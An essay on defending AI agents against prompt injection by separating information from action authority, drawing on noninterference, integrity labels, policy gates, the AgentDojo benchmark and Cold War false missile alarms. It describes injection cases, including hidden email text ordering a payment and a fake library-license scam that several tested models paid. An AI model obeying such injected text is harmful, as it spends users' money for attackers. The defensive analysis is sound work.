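# Separating information channels from action authority in AI agents

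## Information, authority and instructions hidden in data

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as programs that send mail, run code or move money. It reads text that other people wrote, and some of those people may want to use its tools for their own purposes. One proposed safeguard is to separate information channels from action authority. An information channel is a path by which content reaches the agent and may change what it treats as true. Action authority is the right to cause a consequential action, together with the path by which somebody grants that right. Under this rule, called "the split", information channels may inform an action but never authorize one. Designers of missile warning and nuclear command systems faced an older version of the same problem, because a sensor reading had to be able to alert people but not launch a weapon.

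### An assistant with an inbox

Suppose an assistant can read a user's inbox, manage the calendar and pay bills from the user's bank account. The user asks it to summarize the day's mail, which includes a message that looks like a hardware shop's newsletter. Below the last visible line, the sender has hidden a paragraph in white letters on a white background. It claims that the shop's invoice is overdue and instructs the assistant to pay $480 to a certain account before finishing the summary. The user cannot see this paragraph, but the assistant can read it because it receives the message's text rather than an image of it.

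Whether the paragraph leads to a payment depends on the loop in which agents run. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out this loop step by step. The model receives a system prompt from the developer and a request from the user. It then generates a tool call, which is a request for software to run a named tool with given values. Here the call is for today's messages. Software outside the model executes the call, the result goes into the model's context (the running text from which it generates its next output), and the loop repeats. On the next pass, the context holds the developer's prompt, the user's request and perhaps twenty emails, one of which contains an order to pay. If the model now generates a call to the payment tool with the attacker's account number, the software will execute it just as it executed the last one.

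The emails are untrusted data, meaning content that someone other than the user or operator could have written or altered. If the assistant acts on the hidden paragraph, that paragraph is a prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that the agent obeys as an instruction even though nobody with authority gave it.

Attackers have already put hidden instructions on live websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Zscaler, 2026) describes a payment scam disguised as documentation for a Python library. The attacker filled the site with keywords so that it would rank high in searches for the library. In text placed far off-screen and in metadata meant for search engines, the attacker claimed that buying a $3 developer license would fix a certain error. The metadata included a checkout link. Researchers at Zscaler, a security company, built an agent with a browser,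 a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox on 26 different models. The agent made the payment when running on four of them. Nobody has shown that a real agent lost money this way. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger sums than the scam demanded, and Zscaler thinks they may come from earlier attacks.

Most injections on the open web are cruder than that. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. When the researchers fed such pages to 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models given the page as plain text. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) likewise reported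 mostly pranks, search-ranking tricks and amateur experiments, though its count of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Both groups began by searching for known phrases, so they would tend to miss an attack that presents a payment as a routine step and never uses the words "ignore previous instructions".

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

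Programmers who meet prompt injection for the first time tend to think of SQL injection, an attack on databases with the same outward shape. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by pasting whatever a visitor types into a command in the database language SQL:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '...'`

A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early, so the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns everybody's orders.

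Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot, and the database parses the command and fixes its structure before the visitor's text goes into the slot. The text can then no longer become part of the command, and a quotation mark inside it is just another character. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that SQL injection was solved by a change of structure, not by better recognition of hostile queries. The same goes for cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs code that a visitor has typed into it.

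This works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell which characters are commands and which are values. A language model has no such parser. It receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. Developers put markers between the system prompt, the user's request and the fetched data, but the markers are also tokens in the sequence. They may make the model more likely to treat the email as data, but the email can still steer the output, whereas a value in a parameterized query cannot act as a command. So far, neither prompting nor training has made models keep the boundary reliably.

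Even a better-designed marker would leave a difficulty, because the same sentence can be data or something close to an instruction, depending on who wrote it and what the user asked for. English grammar doesn't mark either of these. For example, "Please pay the attached invoice by Friday" is data when the user has asked for a summary, but it is something close to an instruction when the user has written "do whatever my accountant asks in her last email".

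In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison with SQL is therefore dangerous. Teams that expect an equivalent of the parameterized query will design their systems as though one were coming. David C thinks it's quite possible that there will never be one, and recommends limiting what a successful injection can do. SQL injection itself is a discouraging precedent. Attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, because by then developers had built SQL into much of the web without protecting against injection.

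### The confused deputy

David C proposes an older comparison instead. In 1988 Norm Hardy, a systems architect, published *The Confused Deputy*, a short story he called "nearly true", about the timesharing company Tymshare, where many customers ran programs on one shared computer. In his account, the company kept a compiler in a system directory. The compiler recorded statistics about its use in a file in that directory, so the operators had given it a license to write to any file there. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. One customer learned the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and gave that name. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file, the operating system allowed this because the compiler had a license to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

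The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the customer's behalf. Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer who invoked it and the company that had licensed it, and had no way to specify which one it was using for each write. A program in this position is known as a confused deputy.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. Checking the file name against a list of sensitive files fails as soon as someone adds a file. Forbidding output to the system directory breaks legitimate uses. Tymshare added a command that let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions under which a program could open a file, they took fourteen logical "and"s and "or"s. Hardy prefers the capability, a token that both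 identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it, so the trick would fail without anyone checking a name.

The inbox assistant is in the compiler's position. It holds the user's authority over the bank account, the newsletter's sender holds none, and the hidden paragraph works by getting the assistant to use the user's authority for the sender's purpose. The compiler's code had two distinct places where it wrote a file, and a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model has no such places, which makes the assistant's case worse. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable", and passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model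 processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A stranger who sends an email cannot make payments from the user's account, so an assistant that has just read that email should not be able to either.

### The split as an equation

The rule of thumb can be made exact. Let *u* be the trusted input, which here is the developer's prompt and the user's request, and let *d* be the untrusted data, which is the contents of the inbox. Write *A*(*u*, *d*) for the sequence of consequential actions that the agent takes, including details such as the amount and the payee. In its strict form the split requires that

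*A*(*u*, *d*) = *A*(*u*, *d′*) for every *d* and *d′*.

The agent must take the same consequential actions if its inbox is replaced with any other, honest or hostile. Its summary may change freely, because showing the user a summary is not a consequential action in this sense.

Computer scientists call this property noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it for computers that several people share. A group *G* does not interfere with a second group if deleting all of *G*'s commands from any possible history of commands leaves what the second group sees unchanged. For the assistant, *G* is everyone who can send the user mail, and the observers are the bank and the calendar. Deleting *G*'s commands empties the inbox, so the condition becomes *A*(*u*, *d*) = *A*(*u*, ∅) for every *d*, where ∅ is an empty inbox. This is equivalent to the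 equation above, because if every inbox leads to the same actions as the empty one, any two inboxes lead to the same actions as each other, and setting *d′* = ∅ in the equation gives the condition back.

A language model samples its output, so one inbox can lead to different actions on different runs. For real agents, the equality therefore has to hold between probabilities, meaning that changing the mail must not change the probability of any sequence of actions. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a probabilistic form of noninterference for a small programming language in which developers can write agents, and a computer has checked the proofs. Like nearly all such guarantees, this one ignores whether the program terminates. A hostile email that makes the assistant hang, so that the rent goes unpaid, breaks the strict equation, but the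 theorem does not rule it out.

Four requests to the assistant show what the strict form costs.

| The user's request | What the inbox has to supply | Under the strict split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarize today's mail | The content of the summary | Allowed, since no consequential action follows |
| Pay $900 rent to my landlord's saved account | Nothing | Allowed |
| Pay the electricity bill that came this morning | The amount and the account number | Forbidden |
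| If Ana writes that Thursday suits her, book the room | Whether to book at all | Forbidden |

The hidden order to pay $480 fails on every row, as it should. But the equation doesn't distinguish honest data from dishonest data. The electricity company's real bill changes what the assistant does just as the forged invoice would, so the strict form excludes both, along with many of the tasks people want such an assistant to do. Wang and colleagues call these tasks context-dependent and criticize the field for building defenses and tests that mostly omit them.

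In the first row, too, the attacker can still do some harm. The newsletter can include a false statement, for instance that the electricity company has changed its bank details. The assistant repeats it in the summary, and the user, who has the authority to act, pays the wrong account. This doesn't violate the strict split, because the untrusted text only supplied information.

### Endorsement

Endorsement is the usual way to get back the bottom two rows of the table. It is a deliberate step by which a trusted party lets untrusted data influence an action. The assistant might extract a payee and an amount from the electricity bill, show them on a confirmation screen that the model cannot alter, and pay once the user approves. A standing rule can also endorse data, for example by accepting any bill under $100 from a payee the user has paid before.

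Let *e*(*d*) be the part of the untrusted data that the trusted party has endorsed. The equation now requires *A*(*u*, *d*) = *A*(*u*, *d′*) only when *e*(*d*) = *e*(*d′*). If the user has endorsed one payee and one amount, nothing else in the inbox can affect what the agent does, so the white-on-white paragraph is still powerless. The endorsed data can affect it, however. Someone who forges the electricity bill chooses what appears on the confirmation screen, and if the user approves it, the agent sends the money to the forger while still satisfying the equation. The equation therefore limits the attacker to acting through endorsed data, where the protection is only as good as the user's judgment or the rule used to endorse it.

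For this reason Garby and colleagues want every endorsement to be visible. In their language, a programmer has to write each one as a separate operation, so a reviewer can find every place where untrusted data gains influence and ask whether it should. They also prove that letting a piece of data influence actions does not weaken the guarantee that secrets stay secret. They criticize some earlier systems for relaxing restrictions without marking where they do so, because a reviewer who sees a value pass cannot tell whether someone intended it to pass or whether it leaked.

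### Integrity levels and the policy gate

Noninterference is a goal that does not specify how to build a machine that meets it. Most of the method for building one comes from two ideas from the 1970s.

One comes from Ken Biba, whose rules appeared in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Earlier military models dealt with secrecy. Biba wanted to stop unreliable material from corrupting reliable material, so he gave each program and each piece of data an integrity level based on how far it could be trusted. In the version that Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents, a program that reads data below its own level drops to the level of that data, and no program may write to anything above its own level. The assistant starts at the user's level, but when it opens the newsletter it drops to the level of an unknown sender and can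 no longer reach the payment tool, which is at the user's level. This is the same rule as Willison and Bista's, which came some fifty years later. Biba also proposed a stricter policy that forbids a program from reading any data below its own level, under which an assistant could never open its user's mail. Young notes in *Modeling Integrity* that this stricter policy is the only one of Biba's with much lasting influence.

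The sinking rule, applied to the whole agent, blocks more than noninterference does. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the mail and then a $900 rent payment to the saved account. No email affects that payment, so noninterference permits it. But the assistant has already read the mail, so it has sunk too low to make the payment. Labeling individual values instead of the agent avoids this problem. An integrity label records how far a piece of data's source is trusted, and anything the agent derives from that data inherits the label. The amount "$900" came from the user and keeps its high label, while an account number copied from an email carries a low label into any payment that uses it. These labels depend on provenance, the record of where each piece of data came from. If the user pastes a stranger's text into the request box, most systems will mislabel it as the user's own.

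The other idea is the reference monitor, which James Anderson described in 1972. In an AI agent, it is a policy gate, which is software outside the model that permits or blocks each tool call by fixed rules. Anderson set three requirements: every access must go through the gate, the gate must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it is correct.

Each of these is easy to violate with the inbox assistant. If the gate guards the payment tool, but the assistant also has a browser that is logged in to the bank, some payments can bypass the gate. If the assistant can edit the settings file that holds the gate's rules, an injection can change the rules before triggering a payment. If the gate is a second language model that judges whether a payment looks suspicious, nobody can verify the gate, and the email that fooled the assistant may fool the second model too.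 Research systems such as CaMeL and Progent put deterministic checks around a model, using data labels in CaMeL and rules for each tool in Progent.

### How researchers measure a defense

Most published comparisons use two measures. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Neither means much alone, since an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero.

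The most common source of both is AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces and accounts that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built for the purpose. It has four environments, for office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking, with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals between them. Within each environment the researchers pair every task with every goal:

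| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each test, the agent gets a request, such as paying the bill in a certain file, and the data it will read contains an injection, such as an instruction to send as much money as possible to the attacker. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated accounts to see which of the two happened. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report utility both without an attack and under attack. Under attack, a test counts only if the agent finishes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker.

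In the first results, from models of 2024, every model solved less than 66% of the tasks even with no attack present, and attacks on the best agents succeeded in under 25% of tests. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this is because weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's task even when they try to follow the injected instructions. The numbers therefore need to be read together, since a low attack success rate can result from a model's lack of ability rather than its security.

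AgentDojo also contains tasks that the strict split rules out. In one, the agent must pay a bill using the amount and payee given in a file. In another, it must invite a colleague to Slack using the email address on her website. If files and websites count as untrusted data, an agent that followed the strict split would fail both tasks. A defense that scores well on them must therefore be endorsing some of that data, even if its designers don't use the word.

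A benchmark score is also a much weaker statement than noninterference, because the equation covers every possible inbox and the benchmark tries only 629 combinations. Even a 1% attack success rate can be dangerous, since an attacker can send more than one email. If each of a hundred hostile messages had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Attackers can also design adaptive attacks, which use knowledge of the defense they face, and Debenedetti and colleagues made AgentDojo extensible so that others could add them. Narisetty and colleagues object that researchers mostly still test policy gates against the fixed set, which predates the gates.

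## False missile warnings in the United States and the Soviet Union, 1979 to 1983

In the American and Soviet missile warning systems, sensors and computers reported possible attacks, but only a few leaders could order a nuclear launch. Several false alarms between 1979 and 1983 tested this separation of information from authority. Faults and mistakes caused the alarms, rather than an enemy planting false data, so they were an easier test than a prompt injection.

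### From the satellites to the president

After two false alarms in June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two senators to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how the system would detect a real attack. Satellites would see the infrared glow of the rocket motors shortly after launch. Within minutes, a radar called PAVE PAWS would begin tracking missiles fired from submarines, and several minutes after that, the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System would detect missiles fired from Soviet territory. The satellites detect heat and the radars detect solid objects. Something on the ground that glows like a rocket motor may therefore cause a false satellite detection, but no radar will then find a missile where the satellite's data put one.

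The data went to the computers of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate center at Fort Ritchie in Maryland. The satellites and PAVE PAWS also sent data directly to all four posts, while every other sensor reported only to NORAD. An officer at SAC therefore had two displays for detecting a submarine attack, one with data from the sensors and one with data from NORAD.

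When the data suggested a threat, the four posts held a telephone conference. These conferences had three levels, each bringing in more senior people than the last.

| Conference | Who took part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
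| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 | 0 |

Duty officers thus evaluated a possible threat to North America about twice a week. They did not convene a missile attack conference in those years or earlier.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast registered a falling rocket body as a missile from a submarine. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. Odom reported in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the radar data indicated an impact 150 nautical miles off Oregon "with high confidence". He told Brzezinski that the call made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*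 (2022). The other case, in March 1980, involved real Soviet missiles on a training exercise. Odom wrote in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The officers ended the conference after five minutes, once they had established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka.

The other two conferences, in November 1979 and June 1980, had no object behind them at all.

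### A simulated attack on the live screens

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD showed a mass attack. NORAD had been testing its new computers with software that simulated a Soviet strike, and the simulated data had entered the live display. The computers then forwarded the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain, as they were designed to do.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. According to Brown, NORAD staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false and began the procedures for a real one. Within a minute, however, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the sensors did not confirm the attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but radars and satellites that were working normally had detected no missiles or launches.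 Brown wrote that it took less than six minutes to determine that the threat was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's verdict.

Nobody fully explained how the test data had entered the live system. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* repeats this account. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls it a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the precise failure, and in March 1980 he was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Before the alarm, NORAD officials had recognized that testing on the live system was a problem and recommended a separate computer, but their superiors had turned them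 down for lack of funds. The money came after the alarm, and GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, puts the cost of the separate test site at $16 million.

### Zeros and twos

The June alarms began in the circuits between NORAD and the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent a filler message over these circuits so each post could tell its line was working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles. When a chip in the device that assembled the messages failed, it replaced some of the zeros with twos at random, so a field that should have read 000 could read 002 or 200.

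The first occurrence, on 28 May, was brief. SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and Fort Ritchie's showed 9,000. The only response was a technical investigation. The longest alarm followed on 3 June. Pavel Podvig, who studies nuclear forces, reconstructed the event from official accounts for the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). The accounts disagree in places, so the times below (Eastern Daylight Time) are approximate.

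| Time | False displays | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds | |
| 2:27 | | SAC's duty controller sent bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | | NORAD reported all clear |
| 2:29 | SAC's display cleared | Crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
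| 2:39 | | The Pentagon's duty officer convened a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | | NORAD judged the information false |
| 2:49 | | The duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally answered that there was no attack |
| 2:58 | | SAC ended its alert, a minute after the conference ended |

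Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing. The numbers did not follow any pattern that a missile attack would produce; at one point a display showed 220 missiles that had all already landed. Each command post was also seeing a significantly different attack.

Only the first of these reasons is dependable. The other two held because the chip produced random numbers. A fault that sent the same believable attack to every post would have removed both, and the officers might even have taken the agreement among the posts as confirmation. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards that people assumed were independent. This nearly happened in November, when NORAD's computers distributed a coherent simulated attack to everyone. Comparing the warnings with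 the sensors worked in both alarms because the false data entered downstream of the sensors, and the direct feeds bypassed that point.

In June the false attack appeared on screens elsewhere but not at NORAD, whose officers were best placed to judge it. Brown explained to Carter, in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), that information reached NORAD's own screen by another route. NORAD's officers could not check what their computers were sending out.

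On the afternoon of 6 June there was another false warning. NORAD had kept its computers in the 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the error and find its source. A program it had installed to stop false messages failed. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, and Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020. SAC started its engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference, but GAO lists it as having reached that level.

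The failed chip, which cost 46 cents, became the usual explanation for the whole affair. This explanation is probably right but incomplete. Podvig points out that stray twos cannot produce the 9,000 missiles reported on 28 May or the 6 reported on 6 June. In July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

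### What NORAD and SAC changed

The most basic repair changed the format of the filler message, which was sent to show that the line worked. Before June, this message differed from a warning of a Soviet attack only in the value of a few digits, so a fault in one chip could turn it into a warning. After June, the filler was a standard communications test with no field for missiles. A parameterized query similarly keeps a corrupted value from changing the type of message the receiver gets.

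NORAD also began checking its outgoing messages. New programs compared what left the system with what had gone into it, and each message now carried a cyclic redundancy check, a short number that the sender computes from the message and the receiver recomputes. If the two results differ, the message changed on the way. This check alone would not catch a fault that corrupts a message before the sender computes the number, so the comparison with the original input was still necessary. A new display showed NORAD's officers what the other posts were receiving, and an alarm sounded in their command post if the system transmitted a message with actual missile counts. According to GAO, NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning.

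The command posts also opened a permanent voice line. In *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski (1980) told Carter that the Pentagon hoped the line would permit "even more prompt override" of false computer data. SAC also rewrote its duty officer's orders. The officer previously had to alert the bomber and tanker force upon any indication of a missile attack, but now, under most conditions, had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors first.

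Five years later, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), testimony to Congress, reported that false events had continued even though NORAD had dealt with the known faults.

### The call to Brzezinski

The best-known story from these alarms appears in a 1996 memoir by Robert Gates, who had served on the White House staff and later became secretary of defense. Gates had heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked him to confirm the report and to confirm that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back and said that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he assumed that everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was a minute away from telephoning the president when Odom rang again and told him that no other warning system had detected any missiles. Someone had put exercise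 tapes into the computer, which caused the false alarm.

The tapes suggest that the call took place in November 1979, and the National Security Archive's 2012 collection gives that date. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, changed the date to 3 June 1980 after the Archive released more documents in 2020, but still gave the cause of the November false warning. The Archive quotes one document from that release in which Odom wrote of the conference call on 3 June, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie".

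Most of the details in Gates's account fit the June alarm better. It began at about 2:25 a.m. Washington time. SAC's screen showed 200 missiles and then 2,020, close to Gates's 250 and 2,200, whereas the Archive counts 1,400 on the screens in November. SAC was starting its bombers' engines in June, while Brown stated that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated in November. The exercise tapes are the detail most likely to have been mixed in from the November alarm, since Gates was retelling someone else's memory many years later.

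The June 1980 alarm does not fit the story perfectly either. In October 1979 and March 1980, Odom was on the line because the Pentagon had convened a threat assessment conference. On 3 June, such a conference began at 2:49, nine minutes after NORAD had judged the information false. If Odom learned of the alarm only then, it is hard to see why Brzezinski would have spent several minutes expecting to recommend retaliation. Odom may have heard earlier by another route, or the story may have been exaggerated as it was retold.

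### Engines, fighters and command planes

In June 1980, Reginald Bartholomew, a State Department official, reassured his secretary of state that the computer had only a "burglar alarm function" and no direct role in decisions to retaliate, so there was no serious risk of an attack by mistake (Bartholomew, 1980, *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*). He was right about the weapons, but not about the steps that came before their use.

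In November, NORAD launched ten fighters. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a Boeing 747 from which the president could direct a nuclear war, took off without him on board. In June, SAC's crews started their engines twice. On 3 June, the 747's crew "automatically initiated actions preparatory to emergency launch", according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, and had taxied into position when a watch officer told them to hold. Pacific Command's airborne command post took off because a threat assessment conference had been convened, according to the Department of Defense.

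In that last case, Hart and Goldwater report that the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the procedures for such a conference included protecting command aircraft, so a plane took off and stayed in the air for several hours.

No one had assessed the attack as real in any of these cases. Brown told Carter that SAC begins to ready its bombers "even when the data is known to be ambiguous". A person gave each order, but was following a rule that required the action on any indication of attack. In the terms used for the inbox assistant, SAC had endorsed in advance whatever NORAD's display might show, for a limited set of actions. Anyone or anything that could put a number on the display could therefore cause crews to start the bombers' engines.

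The rule was reasonable because missiles from submarines could arrive before bombers with cold engines were able to take off. Hart and Goldwater therefore considered the engine starts prudent, and pointed out that an attack would have required many further steps under senior civilian and military control. Podvig largely accepts this for 3 June, since starting the engines was arguably reversible. But by 6 June everyone knew that the system was producing false messages, and Podvig finds it hard to justify SAC's continuing its alert for thirteen minutes after the conference had dismissed the warning.

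Whether a precaution can be reversed also depends on how an adversary who sees it responds. Reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond in kind. One official replied, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already complained to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought the Soviets had reason to worry. He wrote that false alerts were not rare and was disturbed by "complacency about handling them".

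Sources disagree about how far the November alert went. Brown wrote that nobody had ordered increased alert measures for any nuclear forces. Kimball writes that bomber and missile forces were on "full alert". *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing to launch. That is consistent with Brown's account if the crews reacted to the warning itself without waiting for an order to change their alert level. Kimball's account contradicts Brown's. Brown was writing within two weeks of the event and had access to the commanders, but he also had an interest in giving a reassuring answer.

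### Did the system work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June. In their view, "the total system worked properly" because, although the electronic part produced false information, the human part evaluated it correctly and prevented anything irrevocable. Brown had said much the same about November.

The senators also wanted to protect the arrangement that had made this possible. The Air Force had split management of the warning system among four commands, and many officers agreed that one commander should be in charge. SAC, which already maintained and operated the sensors, was an obvious candidate. Hart and Goldwater supported putting the equipment, budgets and maintenance under one commander, but they advised keeping responsibility for determining whether the country was under attack separate from responsibility for responding. The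 two tasks call for different considerations, and both would fall in the same few minutes of extreme pressure. Everyone the senators consulted agreed, though they admitted that there had been "little or no formal study" and called the conclusion intuitive.

The 3 June timeline gives some support to that intuition. NORAD, which assessed attacks but had no bombers at risk, reported all clear within three minutes. SAC, which stood to lose its bombers if it waited, started their engines even though, as Hart and Goldwater report, it had telephoned NORAD and heard that there was no sign of a launch. But separating assessment from response also let the error spread, because the officers assessing the warning could not see what the officers responding to it were seeing. That fault lay in how the systems were connected, and the new display at NORAD fixed it without merging the two jobs.

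Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, is less convinced that the system worked. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his 1993 book, *The Limits of Safety*, he argues that the same false alarms could have had worse results in other circumstances. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, the sensors would have detected launches. If the two governments had been in a crisis, officers might have been readier to launch the bombers. Sagan also thinks defense officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the command system badly. They had persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof, so they were slow to learn from its failures.

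The sequence of events supports Sagan on that last point. After November, NORAD's commander reported that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition, but within three months a different fault had again put false missiles on the screens. The safeguards were designed to stop simulated data, and this time the cause was the chip. The coincidence Sagan fears was also plausible, since four Soviet missiles had set off a threat assessment conference that March.

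Podvig objects to the confidence in human judgment. The officers had direct sensor data showing no attack, and NORAD had told them so by telephone, yet they kept working through their procedures for half an hour because a screen showed random numbers. Podvig suggests that the checklists had no option for distrusting the display, and that the operators did not feel able to invent one. Hart and Goldwater raised the opposite concern, that the controllers might not have recognized a real attack if it had followed a burst of erroneous data. An officer trained to worry about that possibility has a reason to continue an alert even after the sensors show no attack.

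### Petrov's decision

All the American alarms that were not triggered by a real object came from faults in computers or circuits, while the sensors worked correctly. In the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983, the satellite system itself was at fault. The newly installed system signaled that the United States had launched a small salvo of missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, judged the alarm false. According to Kimball, he later said that he had gone against standard protocol by keeping the alert from Moscow. He reasoned that nobody would begin a war "with only five missiles".

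Petrov could not check the warning against radar, as the officers at SAC and the Pentagon had done. Soviet early-warning radars could not detect a missile launched from the United States until it had risen above the horizon, many minutes into its flight. They showed no missiles, but they would have shown none that early in a real attack either.

A short calculation shows the difference. When a piece of evidence *r* comes in, the odds that an attack is under way change as follows:

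new odds = old odds × P(*r* | attack) / P(*r* | no attack).

In June 1980, working satellites had registered no launches. They would almost certainly have registered some if the Soviet Union had fired 2,000 missiles, so the lack of detections made an attack much less likely. In Petrov's case, the radars had shown nothing yet. This was certain whether or not there was an attack, so it did not change the odds.

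The small number of missiles did influence the officers. A surprise attack meant to disarm the Soviet Union was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, whereas a new and poorly tested system might well produce five false detections. This inference was sensible, but it depended on a belief about how wars start. An officer who expected a small first salvo, perhaps to destroy the command centers, could have seen the same screen and concluded that the attack was real. Podvig cautions that the real story is "a bit more complicated" than the remark about five missiles suggests.

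Petrov's duty was to evaluate the warning and report it. Only the Soviet leadership under Yuri Andropov could order a launch, so Petrov could neither start a war nor forbid one. He controlled an information channel. Withholding the alert mattered because his superiors might have acted on it in the few minutes they would have had.

### When there is no time to judge

The officers between a satellite and a president are supposed to turn information into a decision, which takes time. An intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, and a submarine missile arrives sooner. Much of that time passes while the sensors report and the command posts confer. In Gates's story, Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. On 9 November 1979, it took six to eight minutes to dismiss a false warning, even though every sensor was working and there was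 no attack to detect. On 3 June 1980, the conferences ended 32 minutes after the first false display, by which time a real attack would have been over.

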